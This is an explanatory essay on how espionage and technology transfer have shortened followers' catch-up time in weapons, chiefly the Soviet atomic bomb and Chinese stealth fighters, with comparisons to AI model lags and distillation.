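# How Espionage and Technology Transfer Shorten a Military Follower's Lag, from the Atomic Bomb to AI

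## What a follower's lag is and how outside help can shorten it

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. By then, Soviet agents inside the American and British programmes had sent Moscow about 10,000 pages on how to build the weapon, and the case became the standard example of a country catching up in a military technology by spying. Followers have also caught up with other kinds of help. Britain gave the United States many of its military secrets in 1940. After the war it sold jet engines to Moscow, and Soviet teams took what they could find of Germany's rockets. How much of a follower's speed comes from outside help is now a question in artificial intelligence too, where Chinese developers release models a few months behind the best American ones.

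To know how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project, one would need to know when Soviet scientists would have tested a bomb without it, and nobody does. The four years between the first American and Soviet tests measure only how long the Soviet Union took. The spying also began before those four years. According to Ord (2022), a Soviet agent sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that found a bomb feasible, in September 1941. Soviet scientists had other help too, including an official American account of the project that they read in August 1945 and uranium found in defeated Germany. They still had to do much of the work themselves, whatever documents they had. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* names the shortage of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry among the things that slowed the Soviet builders most.

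### Lag and time saved

The *leader* is the state or developer that has a capability first, and a *follower* is one that reaches it later. The follower's *lag* is the time between those two dates. *Time saved* is a difference between two lags:

time saved = lag without outside help − actual lag

Historians can often date the actual lag to the day, but they can only estimate how long it would have been without outside help. Ord reports that people often put the gain from Soviet spying at one to two years, and adds that it is "impossible to know for sure". If that estimate is right, the lag without spying would have been five to six years, with the Soviet test coming between August 1950 and August 1951, and spying shortened the lag by between a fifth and a third.

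Even the actual lag depends on what counts as having the capability. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. Americans in the late 1940s kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years" without saying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a means of striking American cities. The same problem affects the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had in 1952. The Soviet Union was one year behind if its 1953 test counts, but that device drew most of its power from fission. If only the 1955 test counts, the lag was three years.

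The lag is harder to measure in AI, because capability rises gradually and no single test shows that the follower has caught up. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, therefore separates two measures. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

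Suppose the leader scores 120 on some index today and gains 2 points a month, while the follower scores 100 and gains 1 point a month. The leader stood at 100 ten months ago, so the backward-looking lag is ten months. The follower needs twenty months to reach 120, so the forward-looking lag is twenty months. At steady speeds, the backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so the two are equal only when both sides move equally fast.

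The backward-looking and forward-looking lags also differ for real models. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The American company Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend for Chinese models suggested that one would match it in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of eleven months.

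The backward figure uses scores already achieved, but the forward one is a forecast and may already have proved too long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds on a different index that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in early November. Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model that scaling01 rates about equal to Mythos Preview.

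A backward-looking lag also depends on the date from which it is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a follower's model became available for download to the first day a leader's public model had scored at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that gave 64 days. Counting back from 3 December instead gave 93 days, because 29 days had passed and the follower had published nothing better. Only the 64-day figure is a lag in the sense defined above. It is based on public releases, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

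### What reaches the follower

A *channel* is a route by which knowledge or hardware reaches the follower. The older channels are theft, authorised transfer, purchase, capture in war and open publication. AI has added distillation, explained below. The time a channel saves depends largely on what the follower gets through it, and the Soviet bomb programme got most of the things a follower can.

The smallest form of outside help is proof that the weapon can be built. Ord describes this as a single bit of information, important because governments hesitate to pay for a weapon that may turn out to be impossible or decades away. Hiroshima gave every government that proof for the atomic bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says that Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority exactly two weeks later.

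A follower that obtains a design doesn't have to search among alternatives. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their designers, under pressure to finish quickly, copied it. From a working specimen, such as a jet engine, a follower can learn what the finished product looks like and how well it performs, but much less about how to make another.

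Foreign materials and machine tools can let a follower skip a step of production. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. This would have brought the bomb forward by a year only if the reactor was the *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary step, which sets the finishing date.

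Outside help can also come from people, who bring *tacit knowledge*, or skill gained through practice that documents do not fully capture. The Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany, including Nikolaus Riehl, who became a key figure in the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors.

The U.S. Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and tried to rank the ways technology is transferred by how much they pass on. It put design and manufacturing know-how first, above all when the seller also teaches the buyer. Next came "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line. Products sold with detailed operating or maintenance instructions came third, because the know-how in them dates from when the maker designed them. Product sales by themselves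 usually passed on little of current practice. The panel measured no delays and relied on its members' experience. Many of them were executives of firms that sold such products and had reason to want those sales left free. Still, the panel's general rule, that a more active relationship between seller and buyer transfers more, is useful to compare with the cases.

In practice the channels overlap. The United States was shipping goods and industrial information to its Soviet ally under the Lend-Lease programme, and Ord notes that Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the official shipments. Publication helps only readers who recognize why the work matters. American physicists published their creation of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium, in a prominent journal. Soviet scientists noticed the article three years later,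 after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. A follower's ability to understand, reproduce and use what it receives is called *absorptive capacity*.

### The same routes in AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that answer text with text by passing it through a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. During *training*, computers run enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its answers. The weights hold what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so anyone who has them can run and modify the model. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train, test and run a model, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given date.

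Developers differ in how much access to their models they give outsiders. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text through a procedure hidden from the user. Users reach such a model through a chat page or an *API*, an interface that lets their own programs send requests in bulk. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone may download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Most models that people call open source do not qualify, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The difference is large for a follower, because weights let it use the leader's product, while data and code would help it learn to make one.

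*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A follower can send the teacher many questions through the API and train its own model on the answers. scaling01 uses the term more loosely, to include cases where the teacher only judges the student's answers.

Most of what followers obtain in AI has an older counterpart, though none fits exactly.

| What reaches the follower | Older case | In AI | Where the likeness is loose |
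|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Hiroshima | A leader's model on public sale | Customers can also question the model, which makes distillation possible |
| A design | Fuchs's account of the plutonium bomb | Research papers, stolen training code | Code runs as soon as someone copies it, given data and compute |
| A working specimen | Jet engines sold to Moscow | Weights, stolen or downloaded | Further copies cost almost nothing |
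| Materials and machine tools | Captured German uranium | AI chips | A follower can also rent chips in another country |
| People with skill | German specialists | Researchers who change employer | They usually move by choice, often between firms in one country |

The third row matters most for the precedents. The buyer of a jet engine needed alloys, tools and trained workers to make a second one, whereas the holder of a model's weights can run as many copies as its computers allow on the first day. Weights are more like the engine when the follower wants to build the next model itself, because they reveal only part of how the maker arrived at them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The Defense Science Board made the same observation about manufacturing know-how fifty years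 earlier.

Distillation has no close precedent. It resembles purchase, because the follower may be an ordinary paying customer, and it resembles instruction, the most effective transfer on the Board's list. But the follower learns from the product rather than from its makers, who explain nothing about how they built it and can cut off a customer they suspect.

### Kinds of evidence, and the history nobody observes

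There are several kinds of evidence on how much time outside help saves. Theory gives reasons why copying should be quick or slow, but no dates. Archives show what arrived, when, and who read it; Kurchatov's written assessments of the stolen papers, for example, survive. Statistical studies compare many firms, industries or countries that had more or less help, and have to account for other differences between them. Company and government reports draw on information that outsiders lack, such as the account records behind a distillation campaign, but their authors often want the reports to lead to a policy or a penalty. Scenarios start from an assumed theft and work out what would follow, so the size of the effect is largely assumed too.

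Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models, measure the lag but don't show its cause, and the measured lag varies with the test. The research group Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind on average in 2026 on its general index, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on hacking and related skills. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

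Nobody can observe how the follower would have done without the help, and this weakens all of this evidence. Historians of the bomb have had to use substitutes for that unobserved history, and each has a flaw.

One possible baseline for measuring the effect of outside help is the follower's own plan. Kurchatov's first schedule called for bombs in 1947, and by that measure the Soviet programme finished two years late despite the help it received. But the schedule was too optimistic, and Kurchatov had already read the intelligence when he wrote it, so it doesn't show how long the programme would have taken without help.

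The gap between outsiders' forecasts and the actual date seems a more promising measure of what espionage contributed, but it also includes the forecasters' other errors. In an October 1946 estimate quoted in a history published by the CIA, American intelligence predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Gordin notes that the forecasters did not explicitly allow for espionage, so their dates seem to show when the bomb would have arrived without it. But they also failed to account for Stalin's readiness to drive a starving economy towards one goal.

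Comparing the Soviet Union with other countries does not show how much outside help shortened its lag either, because countries differ in effort and resources at least as much as in the help they receive. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with permission. France tested its first in 1960 and China in 1964.

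The best substitute is to go through the programme step by step. Ord reports that the historian Richard Rhodes estimates a saving of two years this way, mainly because spies told Moscow about the plutonium route in March 1943, and it would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. Readers can check this reasoning, but it assumes that Soviet physicists would not have found the route themselves in the meantime, and that starting on it earlier moved the final date. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union's strong physics community could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though he thinks more slowly. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the saving is hard to quantify at all, because Soviet scientists redid the American work independently and because most of the labour in a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium. One to two years is therefore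 an informed guess, and it could be off by that much.

There are more data on AI, but it is still hard to isolate the effect of outside help. scaling01 observes that the scores of leading Chinese laboratories have risen faster than those of American ones since the autumn of 2025, and suggests distillation as one reason. The scores would show the same pattern if following were easier than leading, if the Chinese laboratories had trained hard for the skills the index tests, or if scaling01 had happened to pick the two fastest-improving laboratories. Controlled experiments give better evidence, because a researcher can train the same student model with and without a teacher's outputs and compare the results. This measures how much the outputs changed that model's scores. The number of months they saved a laboratory also depends on what its staff would have done without them, which no experiment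 has tested.

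## Theories of why copied knowledge saves much time or little

How much time outside help can save depends on what makes the weapon hard to develop. A stolen design can save years if the hard part is working out what to build, but may save very little if the hard part is learning to build it or getting the materials.

### The advantages of coming second

In the 1950s, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised after Britain had *advantages of backwardness*, because they could start with the newest machinery, which others had already paid to develop. Scholars of international relations later applied the idea to weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think it no longer holds for advanced weapons, but they explain why people expected copying to help. The imitator saves much of the cost of research and avoids the leader's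 mistakes, including projects that could never have worked. It can spend the savings on improving the design.

Japan's navy used copying to catch up before the First World War. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made. The Japanese bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 Japan could commission two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. An article in China-US Focus argues that China can also build weapons faster and more cheaply by imitating American ones. It adds that being behind creates an opportunity but doesn't guarantee success, because a backward power can also copy badly.

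These arguments are mostly about money. To see the effect on time, suppose there are four possible methods of making a material, only one works, and each takes six months to try. A developer who tries them one after another in random order needs two and a half tries on average, or fifteen months. A follower that knows which method works needs six months, so it saves nine. A follower that learns only that one method fails has three left and needs two tries on average, so it saves three months. If the developer can afford to try all four at once, it also finishes in six months, and knowing the right method saves a follower only money and staff.

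Bare proof that the thing can be made, such as Hiroshima gave, leaves this search as long as before, though it may start sooner.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Acquisition Talk's *The reason bureaucratic planning doesn’t resolve weapons risk* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft carrier, whose crew can get an aircraft off the deck even though nobody can list in order every task needed to do it. A spy with a camera can take only explicit knowledge, which is whatever people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

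MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial even for the atomic bomb, whose physics was widely understood. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work.

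The United States made a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank in the 1980s and later could not reproduce it. According to Gilli and Gilli, recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Most of the experienced staff had left and few written records survived, so the case doesn't show how much good records alone would have helped.

Tacit knowledge can also be essential without being what delays a programme, since a country with every necessary skill still cannot build a bomb without fissile material. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* starts from a long list of things a nuclear programme needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site.

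### What a follower is able to absorb

The best-known account of absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, is Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1990 study of firms. They argued that this ability depends largely on what a firm already knows. Research therefore produces results and also makes the firm better at using other people's, so a firm that stops doing research in order to copy its rivals will gradually get worse at copying.

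For weapons, the capacity to use copied knowledge includes factories and machines as well as expertise. Gilli and Gilli describe how the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. The method needed computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could make, so the information was of little use without them. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, similarly attributes China's better weapons to the combination of access to foreign technology and improved manufacturing at home.

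One might conclude that the strongest followers gain most from outside help, but they also need it least. A made-up calculation shows the effect. Let *c*, between 0 and 1, be a follower's capacity. Suppose it can use a share *c* of a stolen design, and would need 10 × (1 − *c*) years to work out the whole design alone. The time saved is then

10 × *c* × (1 − *c*) years

A weak follower with *c* = 0.1 saves 0.9 years, a middling one with *c* = 0.5 saves 2.5 years, and a strong one with *c* = 0.9 saves 0.9 years. The exact curve is an assumption, but the gain will be largest somewhere in the middle whenever weak followers cannot use the help and strong ones would soon have managed without it. If Holloway is right that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, they were towards the strong end.

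### Gilli and Gilli on growing complexity

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, researchers at the NATO Defense College and ETH Zurich, combine the ideas of tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity in an argument about how the advantage of copying has changed over time. They reason that copying beats inventing only if the follower can acquire the means of production fairly easily and the leader's know-how reaches the follower before the weapon is obsolete. They argue that both conditions held around 1900 and that growing complexity has since undermined them.

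A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, ten times as many parts make roughly a hundred times as many pairs in which one part might interfere with the other, though most never will. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's near-invisibility to radar.

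This raises the barrier to entry, because civilian industry no longer has the necessary skills and tools. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today even an experienced arms manufacturer cannot easily move from building aircraft to building ships.

Complexity also slows the spread of know-how, because it is now divided among thousands of people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what a follower needs. Stolen files do not fill the gap either. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, that stolen designs may be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders cannot understand, or omit how to produce certain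 materials.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. The first is Germany after 1906, when Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building warships for slightly more than a decade. Its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design, and the navy's chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines. Germany nevertheless had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots hit their targets, compared with 2.3 percent of German shots.

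The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had far more help than Germany. Its hackers stole about fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It also bought Russian aircraft and engines, and spent about $22 billion developing its own engine between 2010 and 2015. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. It still lacked its intended engine, and parts of its shape made it easier to detect. The project had taken about twenty years, as long as the F-22 had taken.

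The two cases support the claim that a modern fighter is harder to match than a battleship was, though the countries differed in many ways besides the weapon. They are weaker evidence of how much time outside help saves. Germany's lag behind the *Dreadnought* was short even though it made little use of British know-how. China took as long as the United States, but it started with experience of building only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so outside help may have saved it many years.

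The article also appears to understate the saving in money. It cites $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and calls this an advantage of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

Gilli and Gilli's strongest evidence may be the cost to the United States of resuming production of its own fighter, the F-22. Production stopped in 2011, and six years later an Air Force study found that restarting the line would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft, even though the country had every drawing and its own earlier experience. But the study estimated dollars rather than time, and part of the money would presumably go on tools and suppliers rather than on recovering lost skill.

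China's industry has made progress since 2019. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) also covers a second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35.

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) replied to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and Gilli and Gilli answered them there. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the objection the two had heard most often was that a state with enough political will can find a way. He answered that will cannot replace years of practice. China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s, he said, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the pair added that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

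Schmid's *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) offers contrary evidence from patents. It finds no support for the view that the modern defence sector holds back the spread of its technologies. However, patents record explicit knowledge, while the argument about complexity mainly concerns tacit knowledge.

### Having a weapon and being able to use it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the US Department of Defense, had already explained delay differently, in what he called *adoption-capacity theory*. A state that understands a new technology, and can even make it, still has to pay for it in quantity and reorganise its armed forces around it. When money is the main obstacle, rich states adopt the technology soon and poor ones may never adopt it. When reorganisation is the main obstacle, even rich states can be slow, because officers must give up the roles they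 trained for. A younger force with fewer established habits may then overtake an older one.

Aircraft carriers are one of Horowitz's cases. After the Second World War, carrier technology spread further than the practice of carrier warfare, which also needs trained aircrews and deck crews, escorts, and admirals willing to plan a fleet around aircraft. Because of the cost, most navies chose alternatives.

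Horowitz and his critics agree that followers can be slow, but disagree about where the delay occurs. Gilli and Gilli quote him as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. They had already disputed his theory in an exchange over suicide bombing, where they stressed tactical incentives in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli 2015). Incentives matter to the theory because a force that hasn't adopted a method may be unable to, or may have no use for it.

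Horowitz leaves open how much military advantage the leaders in AI would keep. They could keep little if private companies drive the technology, because its military uses could then spread quickly, but they would keep more if those uses need much that commercial AI doesn't provide. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI with electricity and notes that twenty years after the electric dynamo appeared, even the best observers could not foresee how it would change warfare. The leader may therefore spend years working out how to use AI.

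### A bottleneck model

All these theories say which steps are slow. How much a programme gains from speeding up one of them depends on the other steps. Suppose that a bomb programme needs *D* years to design the weapon and *M* years to produce the material for it. The two run in parallel, and assembly and testing then take *A* years. The programme cannot start assembly until the slower of the first two is finished, so the total time is

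*T* = max(*D*, *M*) + *A*

For example, if *D* = 3, *M* = 4 and *A* = 0.5, then *T* = 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 years. These numbers are invented.

| Help received | *D* | *M* | *A* | *T* | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | – |
| Stolen designs | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Reactor know-how | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Better reactor know-how | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Designs and better know-how | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

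The stolen designs save two years of design work but don't produce the bomb any sooner, because the finished design would have to wait for material. Reactor know-how saves a year. Better know-how would save no more time, because design would then be the bottleneck. In general, when material takes longer (*M* years) than design (*D* years), cutting *M* by *m* years saves *m* or *M* − *D* years, whichever is smaller.

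In the last row, the designs save a year when combined with know-how, although they save nothing alone. Know-how alone saves one year, so the two together save two. The time a single stolen document saves therefore depends on what else the follower has. It also depends on timing, since know-how that arrives three and a half years into a four-year effort can save at most half a year.

Any cut in *A* shortens the whole programme by the same amount, since no other stage runs alongside it. Gilli and Gilli argue that making the parts work together, which falls under *A*, takes most of the time in a complex weapon, and that stolen designs do little to shorten it. If design is the bottleneck, with *D* = 5, *M* = 3 and *A* = 1, designs that save two years cut the total from six years to four, or by a third. If *A* is ten years instead, the same designs cut the total from fifteen years to thirteen,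 or by 13 percent.

Adoption-capacity theory adds another term, *U*, for the years between the first working weapon and a force that can use it. Much of *U* can overlap with the other terms if the armed forces start reorganising early. Stolen AI weights are an extreme case. If the thief has enough compute and only wants to run the model, *D*, *M* and *A* are all close to zero, and *U* is nearly the whole delay.

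The model treats the steps as separate, but a real programme can move people and money between them. If stolen designs let a director send physicists from the design office to the reactor, *M* falls as well. A better design may also need less material. Help with a step that isn't the bottleneck can therefore shorten the whole programme, though usually by less than it shortens that step.

### What each theory predicts

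The theories point to different channels and different followers.

| Theory | Help that should save most | Where it should save most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages of backwardness | Designs, and news of which routes fail | Industrial states, in technologies with many dead ends | Followers with full designs take as long as similar ones without |
| Tacit knowledge | Experienced people who stay and teach | Work that depends on practice | A team with only documents finishes as soon as one with experienced advisers |
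| Absorptive capacity | Help slightly beyond what the follower can already do | Middling followers | The weakest followers gain as much from the same documents |
| Growing complexity | Long joint production, and even that only partly | Older and simpler weapons | A follower quickly matches a very complex weapon from stolen files |
| Adoption capacity | Money and training in how to use the weapon | Forces that need to change little | Forces that must reorganise deeply use it as soon as those that need not |
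| Bottleneck model | Whatever speeds the slowest step | Programmes with one step far behind the rest | Help with a step that had time to spare, and freed no staff or material, brings the finish forward |

The theories disagree most about documents that arrive without people who have done the work. Such documents should save a capable follower a great deal of time on Gerschenkron's reasoning, and much less on Polanyi's. The theories of tacit knowledge and complexity also disagree about old technology. A 1940s bomb could be copied quickly under Gilli and Gilli's complexity argument, because it has far fewer parts than a stealth fighter. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge gives reason to expect trouble even with the bomb.

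Absorptive capacity is the easiest of these ideas to defend against contrary evidence, because whenever a follower steals a design and makes no progress with it, one can say afterwards that it lacked the capacity. To test the idea fairly, a historian has to judge the follower's capacity from what it had before the help arrived, such as its laboratories, trained engineers and factory machines. The historian should likewise identify the bottleneck, or slowest step, from the programme's own plans and production records before looking at which kind of help seems to have worked.

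## Soviet espionage and the first Soviet atomic bomb

By the end of June 1949 the Soviet Union had made enough plutonium for one bomb, and it tested that bomb on 29 August. Soviet designers had obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, so plutonium was the bottleneck. How much time the spies saved depends on how much they sped up plutonium production and on how long Soviet designers would have needed to design a bomb on their own.

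The production dates come from *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996). Thomas Reed and Arnold Kramish attended a conference near Moscow where veterans of the Soviet programme spoke openly about it, many for the first time. Reed had designed American nuclear weapons, and Kramish had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

### What reached Moscow, and when

The Soviet Union learned some of what it needed from published sources. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book of that name, Soviet researchers learned from The New York Times in 1940 that nuclear research was advancing in the United States and Germany. That same year Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, published a paper on how to calculate the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation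 that this paper led physicists in both Britain and the Soviet Union to discover that a bomb would take kilograms, not tons, of *enriched* uranium (uranium with a higher share of the isotope that fissions most easily). Peierls and Otto Frisch reported this to the British government in 1940. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked it out in the Soviet Union shortly before the German invasion of June 1941 interrupted their work.

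The Soviet Union probably first learned of an actual bomb project from Britain, as the historian John Earl Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The full MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a British civil servant, after a summary had already arrived. The report proposed a method of enriching uranium and estimated that a bomb would take two to three years. Melita Norwood, a secretary in the British project, passed on information throughout the war, though Pruitt considers it unclear how much she helped.

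In the first half of 1943, Soviet intelligence delivered a detailed account of plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium. A country that could build reactors could make a plutonium bomb without enriching uranium, and the Soviets soon came to prefer this route.

Four Soviet spies are known to have worked at Los Alamos. The public knew of only Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass until 1995, when the United States released Soviet cables it had decrypted. These exposed Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he decided to spy. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, used FBI files to identify the fourth, an army technician called Oscar Seborer. They also dismiss "Perseus", a further spy who appears in the memoirs of Soviet intelligence officers, as an invention to protect Hall.

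Fuchs knew far more than the others. He had worked on the theory of the American enrichment plant before he came to Los Alamos, where he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory. Moscow learned from him that some plutonium fissions spontaneously, which rules out the simplest bomb design. Soviet scientists could not have measured this, because they had no plutonium. Fuchs also described the American solution, *implosion*, in which ordinary explosives compress the plutonium. Hall worked on the plutonium bomb too and used a different courier, so the Soviets could compare two accounts.

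Greenglass was a machinist who knew something about the explosive parts. Seborer worked on the circuits that set them off, and The New York Times reported in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three and had been crucial to how quickly the Soviets copied the bomb. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, disagrees in *Oscar Seborer* (2020). He points out that the laboratory gave technicians only the information their own jobs required, and that no one has found a record of what Seborer stole. He judges Seborer to have been about as valuable as Greenglass and much less valuable than Fuchs.

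Soviet military intelligence also had an agent named George Koval, who was born in Iowa and had studied in Moscow. The US Army posted him to Oak Ridge, the enrichment site in Tennessee, and then to a plant in Ohio that made another material for the bomb. His work on radiation safety let him move around both sites. The Russian government revealed his role only in 2007, after his death, and it remains uncertain how much his reports helped.

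Agents at the production sites could not pass on everything their colleagues knew how to do. Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled scientific intelligence in London during the war and later directed all Soviet scientific intelligence, told the Dubna conference that it was almost impossible to steal the details of processing reactor fuel, working the metals or making the weapon. He called these details "know how", which is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

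### How Soviet scientists used the papers

The Soviet government took no action on the MAUD report for almost a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a bomb that would take three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also thought the material from the Cambridge spies was too good and suspected a trap. One Soviet intelligence officer later wrote that Beria thought the enemy was luring the country into spending heavily on work with no future. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after separate information arrived about German research.

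Historians dispute Beria's role in this. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with starting the atomic espionage and first alerting Stalin to the Western plans in early 1942. But Barkovsky said the intelligence services had needed no instructions to follow nuclear research, and called Beria "suspicious and ignorant".

Kurchatov first saw the files in late 1942. He concluded that good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that the intelligence had let the project skip many laborious stages of research and had pointed to new ways of solving the problem.

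Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of work at meetings and seminars, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton saw some of the papers, but many other scientists believed they came from a second Soviet group working on the same problems, and repeated the research themselves. At Dubna, several veterans said they had worked without foreign intelligence, and Reed and Kramish ask how the veterans could have known.

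Redoing the work used up some of the time the papers saved, but Soviet physicists still did not have to search for the right method. Repeating the work also guarded against deliberate or accidental errors in the papers.

For most of the war, however, the project was too small to make much use of the information it had. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, worked on it in early 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. Soviet agents reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945, but Stalin still didn't hurry his own physicists. He began the crash programme only after Hiroshima, nearly four years after Moscow learned that a bomb was feasible.

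According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov then followed the American programme in working on both plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment went badly, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if the material had been available sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used it in a simpler design. Fuchs's knowledge of the American enrichment plant therefore did not speed up the 1949 test.

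The designers copied the American plutonium bomb to save time and because they believed Beria would have some of them shot if the test failed. A design that had already worked twice was the safest choice. Beria still insisted on checking. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could be sure what it was. The scientist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. After the first Soviet test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two had looked the same.

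Soviet designers resented having to copy, and they had a better bomb of their own ready to test on 24 September 1951. It had half the diameter and two-thirds the weight of the first Soviet bomb, used less nuclear material, and produced twice the explosive power. By then they could clearly design a bomb themselves, but it is harder to say when they could have done so without having seen the American one.

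### What the spies could not supply

At the end of the war the Soviet Union had about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits. The United States controlled most of the world's rich ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two percent. About 63,000 people were soon working on mining, and more than 250 survey teams searched the country, eventually finding 50 deposits. But much of the early uranium came from Eastern Europe, especially from large deposits discovered in 1946 in the Soviet zone of Germany.

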